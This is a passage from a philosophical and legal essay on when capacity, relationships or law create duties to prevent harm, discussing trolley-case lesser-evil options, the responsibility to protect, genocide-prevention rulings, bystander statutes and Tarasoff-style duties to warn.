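Wood's case for calling leverage a *source* of responsibility is less convincing. Ruggie and the philosopher Tom Sorell treat wealth and power as means of carrying out responsibilities that a company has for other reasons. Wood answers that being able to help is a precondition of a duty to rescue, so someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning baby. But if "ought" implies "can", ability is a precondition of every duty, including duties that come from contracts or from having caused the harm. In Wood's examples, the company's connection to the people involved singles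 it out. He more or less grants this when he calls such connections the fulcrum of his argument. His view still differs from Ruggie's in practice, because on Wood's view a company can have a duty to act over harm that it neither caused nor contributed to.

Ruggie moved some way in this direction. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which he drafted and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also cover harms "directly linked" to a company's operations, products or services by a business relationship. Under the principle, as reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, companies should try to prevent or mitigate these harms "even if they have not contributed to those impacts".

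Principle 19 and its commentary set out what a company should do in each situation. If it causes harm, it should stop. If it contributes to harm by someone else, it should end its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible. If the harm is only linked to it through a business partner, the right response depends on how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself hurt people. A company with leverage should use it, and one without should try to gain some, for example by offering the partner incentives or joining with other firms. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. Companies don't have to compensate the victims of harms merely linked to them.

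Under the Guiding Principles, a harm falls within a company's responsibility when it is linked to the company's business, and leverage helps determine what the company must do about it. Wood considers this a modest form of leverage-based responsibility, and objects that "directly linked" is too narrow if it excludes abuses two or three tiers down a supply chain.

### Does technical capacity put duties on technologists?

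In the 1600s a family of London barber-surgeons, the Chamberlens, developed obstetric forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) open *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* with these two inventions. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI. As part of this argument, they consider whether the people who control a technology acquire duties because of what it enables them to do.

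Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base one of their arguments on human rights. On one view, states are the first to owe people food, health care and education, but the duty can pass to others when states fail or are unable to act. They borrow the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's phrase "waves of duty" to describe how it spreads outward until it reaches those with the greatest capacity to help. If a technology provides that capacity, the duty falls to its custodians. On the rival view, everyone owes these duties directly, but they are imperfect duties, so each person has discretion over how to fulfil them. Technologists should then do their fair share, which may be large because they are so well placed to help, and they may have to do more when others don't do theirs.

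Capacity alone does not create the duty on either view. On the first, it determines who comes next after a state has failed. On the second, everybody already has the duty, and capacity affects the size of each share. Leverage plays a similar part in Principle 19.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer an argument from beneficence, based on a principle similar to Singer's weak principle. If people can achieve something extraordinarily good with little or minor sacrifice, they ought to do it. The obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. They reply that the cost should be measured against the good it makes possible, and that by this measure it is usually small. But a purely relative measure has the same flaw as Scheffler's multiplier in the endless series. However much a developer has already given, the next contribution will look minor beside a large enough benefit. Gabriel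 and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the rival view that the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters, and say it needs further scrutiny.

The cost of building a technology is different from what its inventors lose by sharing it. The Chamberlens had already paid to develop the forceps. Publishing the design would have taken away their advantage over other practitioners, which is a real loss but not comparable to the deaths that secrecy allowed. They were therefore wrong to keep it secret under Singer's strong principle, but it is unclear whether they were wrong under his weak principle, because a livelihood is morally significant. The cost of building matters again when inventors decide what to develop next, since people who expect to give everything away may not invest. Partly for this reason, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that technologists should get a fair return, but they reject a claim to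 the exclusive benefit.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's thesis concerns sharing benefits, and they treat the control of risks separately, so it does not directly imply that a developer must intervene to prevent harm. The reasoning about capacity would partly carry over. A developer that alone could halt a dangerous system with little sacrifice would be in much the same position as the adult at the pond, and if it had built the system, it would also have helped to cause the danger. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "technologists" for anyone with authority over a technology's design, funding, management or deployment, including investors and policymakers. Often several of these people will be able to act, and each can claim that the others should.

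## Can a harmful intervention be permitted but not required?

Pressing the stop button at Davis station would probably have harmed nobody, but many interventions harm someone, often someone who was in no danger until the intervener acted. Philosophers usually discuss such cases using the example of a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. A pedestrian beside the track can throw a switch and divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one trapped workman.

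The standard view is that the pedestrian may either throw the switch or leave it alone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, call this the orthodox position among non-consequentialists, who deny that the right act is always the one with the best results. On this view she has a lesser-evil justification, meaning that she may kill the workman because doing so prevents a much greater harm to others. The justification permits a killing that would otherwise be wrong, but does not require it. If that is right, it can be permissible to let five people die even when one may save them and would lose little by doing so.

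### The argument for a duty to divert

Philosophers have argued at length about whether the pedestrian may divert the trolley. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, pointed out that they had rarely asked whether the reasons that make it permissible also make it a duty. She thinks that they ordinarily do. Her argument, roughly as Gordon-Solmon and Pummer word it, is this:

1. A person must minimise harm to others when she can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
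2. By diverting the trolley, the pedestrian would minimise harm without violating anyone's rights.
3. Diverting it would not impose an unreasonable cost on her.
4. So she must divert it.

The first premise comes from treating the trolley case as a rescue case. Frowe holds that people ordinarily have a duty to rescue unless doing so would burden them too much or violate someone else's rights. The five on the track need help as badly as the child in Singer's pond, and if neither exception applies, it is hard to see what else could release the pedestrian from the duty.

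The second premise relies on a distinction these philosophers draw between contravening a right, which is acting against it, and violating it, which is contravening it impermissibly. The workman has a right not to be killed, but anyone who thinks the pedestrian may divert the trolley already thinks that she would contravene this right without violating it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, argued in 2008 that diverting does violate his rights. That claim blocks the argument, but it doesn't help defend the standard view, because it makes diverting wrong.

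Alec Walen and David Wasserman dispute the third premise. They argue that throwing the switch makes someone a killer, and that this is itself an unreasonable burden to force on anyone. The argument has some force. Most people think that nobody has to lose a leg to save a child, and having killed a man might be as hard to live with as losing a leg. But the pedestrian who walks away has to live with five deaths she could have prevented, so only the difference between the two burdens is relevant. And if the burden is psychological, a callous pedestrian would have a duty to divert while a sensitive one would not, which seems odd. If the burden is simply being a killer, however she feels about it, we need to know why a justified killing is so bad for the person who does it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer side with Frowe on this point.

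The remaining claim is that people must minimise harm whenever neither excuse applies. Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, argues that this claim is false and separately presents an argument, originally Frances Kamm's, that the pedestrian may leave the trolley on its course. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer also reject the claim, basing their objection on something Frowe accepts.

### Reasons that roughly balance

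Frowe allows that the reasons to minimise harm and the reasons not to contravene a right will sometimes balance exactly, and that a person may then do either. In such a case the pedestrian could minimise harm without violating a right or bearing an unreasonable cost, but would have no duty to. Strictly speaking, this is a counterexample to the first premise, but a small one, because an exact balance is easy to upset. If saving five lives exactly balanced killing the workman, then saving five lives and a sixth person's leg would outweigh it. Defenders of the standard view make a much broader claim, since they think diverting is optional whether it saves five people, six or seven.

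Gordon-Solmon and Pummer therefore restate the premise in the form they think Frowe needs. On this version, a person must minimise harm when the moral reasons to do so outweigh the moral reasons to refrain, and when she can do it without an unreasonable burden. They accept this version for the sake of argument, but deny that two sets of reasons must be exactly equal whenever neither outweighs the other.

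They illustrate this with job offers. If someone is choosing between two corporate law firms that are alike except that one pays slightly more, the extra pay settles the choice. Now suppose she is torn between corporate law, which offers more money and stability, and philosophy, which offers more autonomy and more interesting work. If the law firm raises its offer slightly, she will probably still be torn. If her reasons had been exactly equal, the raise would have settled the choice. They were roughly balanced, meaning that neither set outweighed the other, without being equal. Some philosophers explain this by saying that the two careers are incommensurable, and others by saying that it is indeterminate which is better. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer need only the claim that a small improvement on one side does not always settle the choice.

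In their view, the workman's right and the five lives are related in the same way as the two careers. If so, adding a sixth life need not create a duty to divert, just as a small raise does not create a decisive reason to become a lawyer.

The careers offer different kinds of good, and the switch case also involves different kinds of consideration, even though there are lives on both sides, because the five lives are weighed against a right not to be killed. If only lives counted, pushing a man in front of the trolley to stop it would be no harder to justify than diverting the trolley on to him, and almost nobody believes that. It isn't obvious that such a right has an exact exchange rate in lives saved. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that rough balance is at least as plausible as an exact exchange rate, for which they say Frowe gives no argument. This shifts the burden of proof but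 doesn't show that her conclusion is false.

They also offer a simple model. Let *N* be the smallest number of lives that someone must save before she may contravene one person's right, and let *M* be a number above one. Contravening the right becomes a duty when it would save more than *M* × *N* lives. Suppose *M* is 5, and *N* is 3 for diverting the trolley and 100 for pushing the workman in front of it.

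| | Diverting the trolley on to the workman | Pushing the workman in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 3 | 100 |
| *M* × *N* | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| Forbidden if it saves | 1 or 2 lives | 1 to 99 lives |
| Optional if it saves | 3 to 15 lives | 100 to 500 lives |
| Duty if it saves | 16 or more lives | 501 or more lives |

*N* is higher for pushing because the pusher uses the workman's body to stop the trolley, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer hold that people have a more stringent right against being used in this way than against being killed as a side effect. The multiplier widens the optional range as well as moving it up, so the more stringent the right, the more cases there are in which a person may intervene but doesn't have to. Diverting is optional at 13 different numbers of lives, and pushing is optional at 401.

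The exact figures matter little. Earlier in the same paper, the optional range for diverting runs to about eighteen lives, and the original case, with five, falls well inside the range on either figure. The model also has a sharp cutoff that fits poorly with the idea behind it, since going from fifteen lives to sixteen makes diverting required rather than optional. A defender can reply that the real boundary is blurred and that the model only approximates it with a precise one.

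The model is compatible with much of Frowe's view, because it implies that the pedestrian has a duty to kill the workman when enough lives are at stake. Some explanations of the standard view could make intervention optional in more cases. Joshua Gert distinguishes reasons that help to make an act a duty from reasons that can only make an otherwise wrong act permissible. If part of the case for saving the five is of the second kind, it can justify diverting the trolley without adding to any duty to do so. Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, adds the possibility of permissible moral mistakes, in which a person goes against the better moral reasons without doing anything wrong. She thinks this possibility is compatible with rough balance.

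### An illustration: shutting down a failing service

Suppose, for illustration, that an ambulance dispatch system has begun sending some crews to the wrong address. An engineer has permission to shut it down, but dispatchers would then have to work by telephone, which is slower, and one patient whom the system would have served correctly would die. Suppose also that we treat that patient like the workman, with *N* at 3 and *M* at 5. If the fault would otherwise kill two people before anyone can repair it, the engineer must leave the system running. If it would kill twelve, she may shut the system down or leave it running, and if it would kill twenty, she must shut it down.

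The answer depends heavily on what kind of harm the shutdown does. The engineer would be withdrawing a service from the patient, which is not obviously the same as running him over. If that contravenes a less stringent right, *N* might be 2. Shutting the system down would then be optional from 2 to 10 lives and a duty above that, so an engineer facing twelve deaths would no longer have a choice. People who depend on a service have some claim against anyone who cuts it off, but the weaker that claim is, the fewer lives must be at stake before a permission to stop the service becomes a duty.

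A real engineer would not know the numbers either. She might think there was a one-in-three chance of thirty deaths, which is an expected ten, but it doesn't follow that she should use ten in the model. *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* explains that uncertainty is a special problem here because standard decision theory requires people always to take their best option, while the standard view of lesser evils often lets them decline it. Anyone who holds the lesser-evil view needs a different account of how to decide under risk.

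### Free not to start, but bound to do it well

There are usually better and worse ways to intervene, and a person who is free not to intervene at all may still do wrong by intervening badly. For example, the engineer may be free to leave the system running, but if she does shut it down, it may be wrong to do so without first warning the hospitals.

Joe Horton found a puzzle in this in 2017, which Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out. Two children face a deadly threat. A woman can do nothing, save one of them at the cost of her arms, or save both of them at the cost of her arms. It seems that:

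1. She may do nothing, because saving the children would require such a large sacrifice.
2. It would be wrong to save only one child, because saving both would take no more from her.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
4. So she ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is hard to accept. If the woman dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other, morality would discourage her from giving up her arms to save that child, who would then die.

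Horton's solution makes the duty depend on what the potential rescuer is willing to do. If she isn't willing to save either child, she may do nothing. If she is willing to save one, she ought to save both, and if she won't do that, she ought at least to save the one. Pummer raises two difficulties. First, anyone who makes a great sacrifice for others was evidently willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes one ever goes beyond her duty. Second, suppose two people each keep their arms, but one had been quite willing to give them up and the other never was. Horton's view implies that only the willing one did wrong, even though the other cared less.

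Pummer rejects the third line instead. He imagines someone who can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop her into a pit of red-hot coals. She is permitted to press neither, but if she presses one, it would be wrong to press the first, since that would let a child lose a foot for no reason. Yet Horton's principle implies that if she isn't going to press the second button, she ought to let all hundred die. Pummer rightly finds this implication absurd.

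On his own view, the woman ought to save both children or neither. If she saves at least one, she ought to save both, but if she isn't going to save both, she may still save one. None of this gives her a duty to save anybody. It would be a mistake to infer an unconditional duty to save both from "if she saves one, she ought to save both" and the fact that she will save one. This inference, known as factual detachment, would imply that she must sacrifice her arms, even though she is permitted to keep them.

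Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains the conditional duty by asking what made the rescue optional. In her version, two victims are in a collapsing building, and the rescuer's interest in keeping her arms is the only one that entitles her to stay out. Once the rescuer has given up her arms to save one victim, she has no excuse for leaving the other behind.

A similar conditional duty seems to apply to the trolley pedestrian, although she is free to stand back because of the workman's right rather than any loss to herself. Suppose there is a second sidetrack with two people on it. She may let the trolley go on towards the five, but if she diverts it, she must send it towards the one. Pummer's permission to do the next best thing is harder to extend to her. If she is determined to send the trolley towards the two, one more person will die than if she sent it towards the one, so we can't assume that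 diverting it is better than leaving it alone. The engineer's case is easier. Even if she was free to leave the system running, she must warn the hospitals if she shuts it down, provided that a warning would save patients and take no extra time.

### From a right to intervene to a responsibility to protect

Wars fought to stop massacres kill people who might otherwise have lived, so governments face a version of the trolley problem. In the 1990s they drew criticism both for intervening and for failing to. In 1994 the UN Security Council did not act to prevent genocide in Rwanda, although UN officials and some of the Council's permanent members knew that people connected to the government were planning it. In 1999 NATO used force over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, asked how countries should respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention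 was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. The Canadian government and a group of foundations set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to answer him, and its twelve members unanimously agreed on its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001).

People had been arguing about whether there was a "right to intervene". In Hohfeld's terms this would be a privilege, which leaves open whether a state must intervene. The commission disliked the phrase because it thought the term drew attention to the claims of intervening states instead of the needs of people in danger, left out prevention and help afterwards, and made opponents of an intervention look anti-humanitarian before the argument had begun. It proposed "responsibility to protect" instead. Each state has this responsibility towards its own people. If a state cannot or will not protect them, or is itself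 attacking them, the responsibility falls to the broader community of states.

The commission's criteria for military action mostly describe a permission, though the new phrase sounds like a duty. There must be large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or imminent. The main purpose must be to end the suffering, force must be a last resort and no greater than necessary, and there must be a reasonable chance of success without making things worse. Interveners should seek the Security Council's authorisation first. Like *N* in Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's model, these conditions determine when a war would be warranted. The commission gave no equivalent of *M* × *N*, the further point at which standing back becomes wrong. It did say that the broader community of states must act "in some circumstances", but not which government would have to send its soldiers, so each government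 can say that another should act, as the bystanders at Davis station could.

The responsibility to rebuild is more definite. The commission held that interveners should help fully with recovery, reconstruction and reconciliation, particularly after using military force. A government could therefore have no duty to invade but acquire extensive duties by invading, much like the woman who is free to stay out of the collapsing building. The commission also concluded from the Bosnian war that an intervention amounts to a promise to people in need. The United Nations had declared Srebrenica a "safe area" but in 1995 failed to prevent the massacre of thousands of civilians who had sought shelter there. People who rely on a promise of protection may end up worse off than if nobody had made it, which gives them a complaint even if nobody had a general duty to rescue them.

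Critics of humanitarian intervention feared that powerful states would use the language of human rights to push weaker ones around. The Kosovo war also raised questions about whether separatists had manipulated outside powers, whether negotiators had tried every peaceful option, and whether the war had worsened the abuses it was supposed to stop. The new wording resolves none of these problems, and the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty admitted that questions of legitimacy, authority, effectiveness and political will remained. The wording may even recreate one of the faults it was meant to fix, because anyone who opposes a particular war can now seem to be shirking a responsibility. Treating intervention as a duty is also dangerous because a government can then say it had no choice, when with mere permission it would have to explain why it chose to fight.

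The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any resolution authorising force. The commission asked them to agree not to veto a humanitarian intervention that had majority support, unless their own vital interests were at stake. It did not claim that the law already required this. It also conceded that state practice did not yet support a new rule of customary international law on intervention to protect people, and described the responsibility to protect as an emerging guiding principle.

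### Bosnia v Serbia and the capacity to influence

The Genocide Convention does impose a legal duty on its member states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The International Court of Justice (2007) interpreted this duty when Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia over the killings in Bosnia. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica, mostly between 13 and 16 July 1995. It held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, although it did not find that the government in Belgrade had ordered or controlled the killings or had knowingly helped with a genocide.

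The duty is one of conduct, so a state must use all the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends partly on how much it can influence the people who are committing genocide or are likely to, which depends on things like distance and the strength of its political and other links with them. Belgrade had closer political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to get aid agencies access to the people of Srebrenica. The Belgrade authorities later claimed that they had been powerless. The Court thought this "hardly tallies with their known influence", and found no evidence that they had tried to do anything.

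Serbia could not have escaped responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed. The Court reasoned that several states acting together might prevent a genocide that none of them could prevent alone, so each must do its part. Wood made a similar argument about the bar customers who watched a rape.

Under the judgment, every party to the Convention has a duty to prevent genocide because it joined the Convention, not because it is able to prevent genocide. A state's capacity determines how much it has to do, much as a company's leverage does under the UN principles. The Court expressly declined to decide whether states have any general duty to prevent others from breaking international law.

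It also said that a state's capacity to influence events depends on what the law allows it to do, because every state must act within international law. A country whose army could end a genocide has no duty to invade if the invasion would be illegal. This fits the rule that a duty entails a permission. Anyone who thinks that governments must sometimes fight a humanitarian war without the Security Council's approval has to show first that they may do so, and the judgment provides no support for that. Serbia was at fault for not using the influence it already had over its allies.

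One part of the 2007 ruling fits poorly with the idea of a duty of conduct. The duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the Court held that a state breaches it only if a genocide, or a related act such as an attempt, takes place. If two governments ignored equally serious warnings and the would-be killers in one case changed their minds, only one government would have broken the law.

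On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court held a state directly responsible for committing genocide for the first time, as Becker and Trapp (2026) report in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*. The Court also found that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined its forces in attacking the Rohingya. The judges split nine to six on that finding, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, writes that the Court now recognises that a state may breach the duty once there is a serious risk of genocide. On that reading, a government that ignores a serious warning can be in breach even if the killing never begins.

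## When does private law require someone to prevent harm?

In 1957 Joseph Yania, who ran a strip mine in Pennsylvania, was visiting another operator, John Bigan, on business when Bigan asked him to help start a pump in a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. Yania jumped in from a wall at least sixteen feet high and drowned. His widow sued, alleging that Bigan had taunted him into jumping and then failed to rescue him. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania assumed her allegations were true but dismissed the claim. It held that persuading a mentally competent adult to do something dangerous was not negligence. It also held that seeing Yania in danger gave Bigan a moral duty to rescue him, but no legal duty unless Bigan was legally responsible, at least in part, for the danger.

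In *Yania*, the court applied the traditional rule in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, that nobody has a legal duty to rescue a stranger. The rule is part of tort law, the area of private law that lets injured people sue for compensation. A rider at Davis station with no other connection to McCluskey probably had no legal duty to help him. *Yania* is harsh even under this rule, because Bigan was hardly a stranger. He controlled the trench and had asked for Yania's help, and a court could have found that his alleged taunting helped cause the danger.

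Judges have mostly defended the rule on practical grounds. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California called it "morally questionable" and attributed its survival to the difficulty of deciding how unselfish people must be and of handling cases where fifty people might fail to rescue someone. If fifty people watch a man drown, it isn't obvious which of them should compensate his family.

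### Countries that punish bystanders

An 83-year-old man fell in a German bank and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Security cameras recorded four customers passing him, and a fifth called an ambulance twenty minutes later. He died a week later. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports that a court in Essen fined three of the four between €2,400 and €3,600 and excused the other for medical reasons. The defendants said they had taken him for a homeless man sleeping.

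According to a medical report, the man would have died even with prompt help. That finding would normally defeat a tort claim for causing his death, but the German offence is the failure to help itself. It applies in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and a person can reasonably be expected to give it, particularly if she can do so without substantially endangering herself or breaching other important duties. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

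French penalties are heavier. A bystander who deliberately fails to help faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under sixteen, according to the government guide *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* (Service-Public, 2026). The offence applies only if the bystander knows of the danger and can help without risk to herself or others. In one of the guide's examples, a passenger on the Paris metro can be prosecuted for neither intervening nor alerting staff when he sees a man sexually assaulting a woman. A driver who calls the emergency services but doesn't enter a fast, rising river to free a trapped woman can't be prosecuted.

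A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale cites a 2013 ruling that people must, if necessary, both help in person and call for help, although the French article appears to let them choose between the two. The duty also applies to professionals. The Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, rejected an appeal by an on-call doctor who had received a six-month suspended sentence for failing to assist. These are criminal offences, but a victim in France can also claim damages in the prosecution, so the duty has consequences in private law.

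A few US states, including Vermont, Minnesota and Rhode Island, have milder versions. The Vermont statute, reproduced in Justia's *Emergency medical care* (2018), requires someone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance. She need not help if doing so would endanger her or interfere with important duties to others, or if other people are already helping. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $100, according to FindLaw's *Emergency medical care* (2024).

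If the accident at Davis had happened in Vermont, riders who understood McCluskey's situation would probably have had a duty to press the button. The presence of a dozen other people would not have excused them, because the exception applies only when others are actually helping. The exception might have covered the other riders for as long as the two who pulled at him kept trying.

A general duty to help also needs exceptions for choices the law lets people make. Vermont allows terminally ill patients to take a lethal dose of medication, and its statute *No duty to aid* provides that a patient who does so does not count as exposed to grave physical harm. Without that provision, a relative at the bedside might have a duty to interfere.

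### Facts that create a duty

American courts have kept the rule about strangers but recognise many exceptions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets them out in its third *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the case law that courts may choose to adopt. Under Section 37, a person whose conduct has not created a risk of harm has no duty of care unless one of the next seven sections applies. Schwartz and Appel (2011) explain each section in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*.

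| Section | What creates the duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | A statute that requires someone to protect another person | A local law requires landlords to provide working locks |
| 39 | Earlier conduct that created a continuing risk | A driver has hit another car, whose driver is still in danger |
| 40 | A special relationship with the person in danger | Innkeeper and guest, or school and student |
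| 41 | A special relationship with the person who poses the danger | Parent and child, or employer and employee |
| 42 | Undertaking a service that reduces a risk to the person receiving it | A neighbour agrees to look after someone's pet |
| 43 | Undertaking a service that protects a third person | A community group offers to clear ice outside a shop |
| 44 | Taking charge of someone who seems to be in danger and helpless | A passer-by begins a rescue |

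Section 38 applies only to statutes that *require* someone to act, so a statute that merely permits an intervention cannot create a duty under it. Even when a statute requires action, the court "may" rely on it but need not. Schwartz and Appel, who work for a firm that defends companies, complain that this gives judges too little guidance about which statutes to rely on.

The section 39 duty, which comes from having created a danger, does not depend on fault. A driver who was driving carefully when the collision happened must still take reasonable care to prevent further harm to the other driver. A Pennsylvania court reasoned similarly about a child caught in a store's escalator, in an opinion that Counsel Stack reproduces. The first injury was accidental, so the store did not have to pay for it. But staff could stop the escalator by pressing a button at either end, and the store had a duty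 to stop it within a reasonable time. The court based this duty on the child's status as a business visitor, though section 39 would also support it.

Indiana's leading case on special relationships involves another escalator. Past Paper Hero's *L.S. Ayres & Co. v. Hicks* describes how a department store escalator caught the fingers of six-year-old John Hicks and kept running for roughly seventy more steps, which made his injuries worse. The jury found that the store had not been negligent in choosing or building the escalator. But the state's highest court held in 1942 that a business must try to rescue a helpless visitor injured by something under its control, as Lexplug's *L.S. Ayres & Co. v. Hicks* explains. Another shopper would ordinarily have had no such duty, even if standing beside the stop button.

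Control over a dangerous person can create a duty to people the controller has never met. The California court in *Tarasoff* discussed a 1967 federal case in which the Veterans Administration arranged for a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The farmer let the patient come and go outside working hours, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The Veterans Administration had no special relationship with the wife, but the federal court held it liable for her death. Section 41 covers custodians for this reason. A strong passer-by might be just as able to restrain the patient, but has no responsibility for him.

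These categories overlap, and Abraham and Kendrick (2019) argue in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* that lawyers would do better without a separate idea of "affirmative duty". A driver must brake for a pedestrian, and nobody calls this a duty to rescue, because failing to brake is part of driving badly. Abraham and Kendrick think many supposed failures to act are likewise ordinary careless conduct. The escalator cases support their view, since leaving an escalator running with a child's hand in it is a careless way to operate an escalator. The argument is less convincing for the shopper beside the button, who was not operating anything.

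State courts also disagree about the Restatement. Schwartz and Appel note that Delaware's Supreme Court declined in 2009 to adopt any part of the third version. Gould (2022) explains that Arizona's Supreme Court rejected its framework for duty and looks instead to special relationships, undertakings and public policy. Arizona judges no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, whereas the California court in *Tarasoff* called it the most important consideration.

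### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a voluntary outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff to destroy the copies and take no action to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

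Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. The account above is what the parents alleged, and the Supreme Court of California decided only whether they would have a legal claim if it were true. It held that they could have one against the therapists and the university but not against the police.

The therapists were permitted to warn Tarasoff, although they argued that a warning would have breached Poddar's confidence. Since 1965, California's Evidence Code had included an exception to the confidentiality of psychotherapy for cases where a therapist had reasonable cause to believe that a patient was dangerous and that disclosure was necessary to prevent the danger. The American Medical Association's ethical principles also allowed doctors to reveal confidences when necessary to protect someone.

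The court used this permission to answer an objection, not as the source of the duty. A duty to warn would have conflicted with confidentiality if confidentiality had forbidden every warning, but the exception showed that the legislature did not value confidentiality that highly. In a footnote, the court quoted two scholars, Fleming and Maximov, who conceded that the exception "does not impose on him a duty" to disclose.

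The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. Under the second Restatement, which was then current, a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person could create a duty to protect the victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough. It declined to decide whether a foreseeable danger would have been enough on its own.

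The court's ruling on the campus police shows how much depended on the relationship. The police had also heard about the threat, and they could have warned Tarasoff about as easily as the therapists could. The court nevertheless held that they had no duty to warn her, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. It also considered whether the officers' actions might have increased the danger, but found no facts in the record to suggest it.

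Calling the relationship "special" doesn't fully explain why it should create a duty. Poddar was a voluntary outpatient, so his therapists had much less control over him than a hospital has over someone in a locked ward. In California's earlier cases of this kind, the defendant had a relationship with both the dangerous person and the victim. The court acknowledged that it was making a choice, writing that "legal duties are not discoverable facts of nature" and that they depend on considerations such as moral blame, the prevention of future harm and the burden on the defendant. It also observed that courts usually create new duties to act by adding to the list of special relationships instead of rejecting the old rule outright.

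The duty is to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist might warn the victim, tell someone likely to pass on the warning, call the police or do something else. A therapist does not breach the duty just because a reasonable professional judgment turns out to be wrong. Justice Mosk, who agreed with part of the decision, doubted that Moore, who had notified the police, should have had to do more.

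The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. The dissent cited a study that supports this. Psychiatrists had judged 989 people too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but a court ruling forced their transfer to such hospitals. Over the next year, only seven acted or made threats dangerous enough to be sent back. At that rate, about 140 warnings would be needless for each one that was justified. The majority replied that saving lives justified the unnecessary warnings.

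The figures don't apply easily to Poddar, who had announced a plan to kill a particular woman and whose therapists had allegedly predicted that he would do it. The figures are a better argument against the other half of the ruling, which covers therapists who should have predicted violence but did not. Mosk rejected that half for this reason, and would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence.

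The therapists' lawyers and the psychiatrists also argued that patients would be less open, or would avoid treatment, if they knew a therapist might have to warn someone. The majority called this speculative and pointed out that therapists had been free to disclose such threats for years. That reply has some force, but patients might mind disclosure more if therapists were required to make it rather than merely allowed to.

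The parents also complained that the therapists had failed to have Poddar confined. The court rejected this claim because a California statute protected public employees from liability for decisions about whether to confine someone for mental illness. The therapists could therefore face a claim for failing to warn Tarasoff, but not for failing to seek Poddar's confinement, even though confinement might also have saved her.

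### States that chose a permission instead

Some legislatures later narrowed the duty, and others left therapists with only a permission. In 1985 California made therapists liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable person. A 1979 Texas statute allows therapists to tell medical or law enforcement personnel when a patient is likely to injure someone imminently, but doesn't require them to.

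The Texas Supreme Court decided *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999) on this difference. A psychiatric patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather. She warned neither the family nor the police, and the patient killed his stepfather soon after leaving hospital. The court held that she had no duty to warn anyone. The statute permitted her to tell the police but did not require it, and it did not permit her to warn the stepfather, so a duty to warn him would have required her to break the law.

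French law instead derives a permission from a duty. Service-Public's guide states that the duty to assist someone in danger overrides professional secrecy. In its advice about terrorism, the national medical council (Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins) lists the article that punishes people for failing to prevent serious crimes among the provisions that let a doctor break confidence.

In California, the court based a duty to disclose on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and the permission to disclose removed an obstacle to that duty. In Texas, the court took the legislature's choice of "may" as a reason not to create such a duty. Whether companies whose chatbots receive threats should have a similar duty is a separate question, partly because it is unclear whether a company's relationship with a user can support one.

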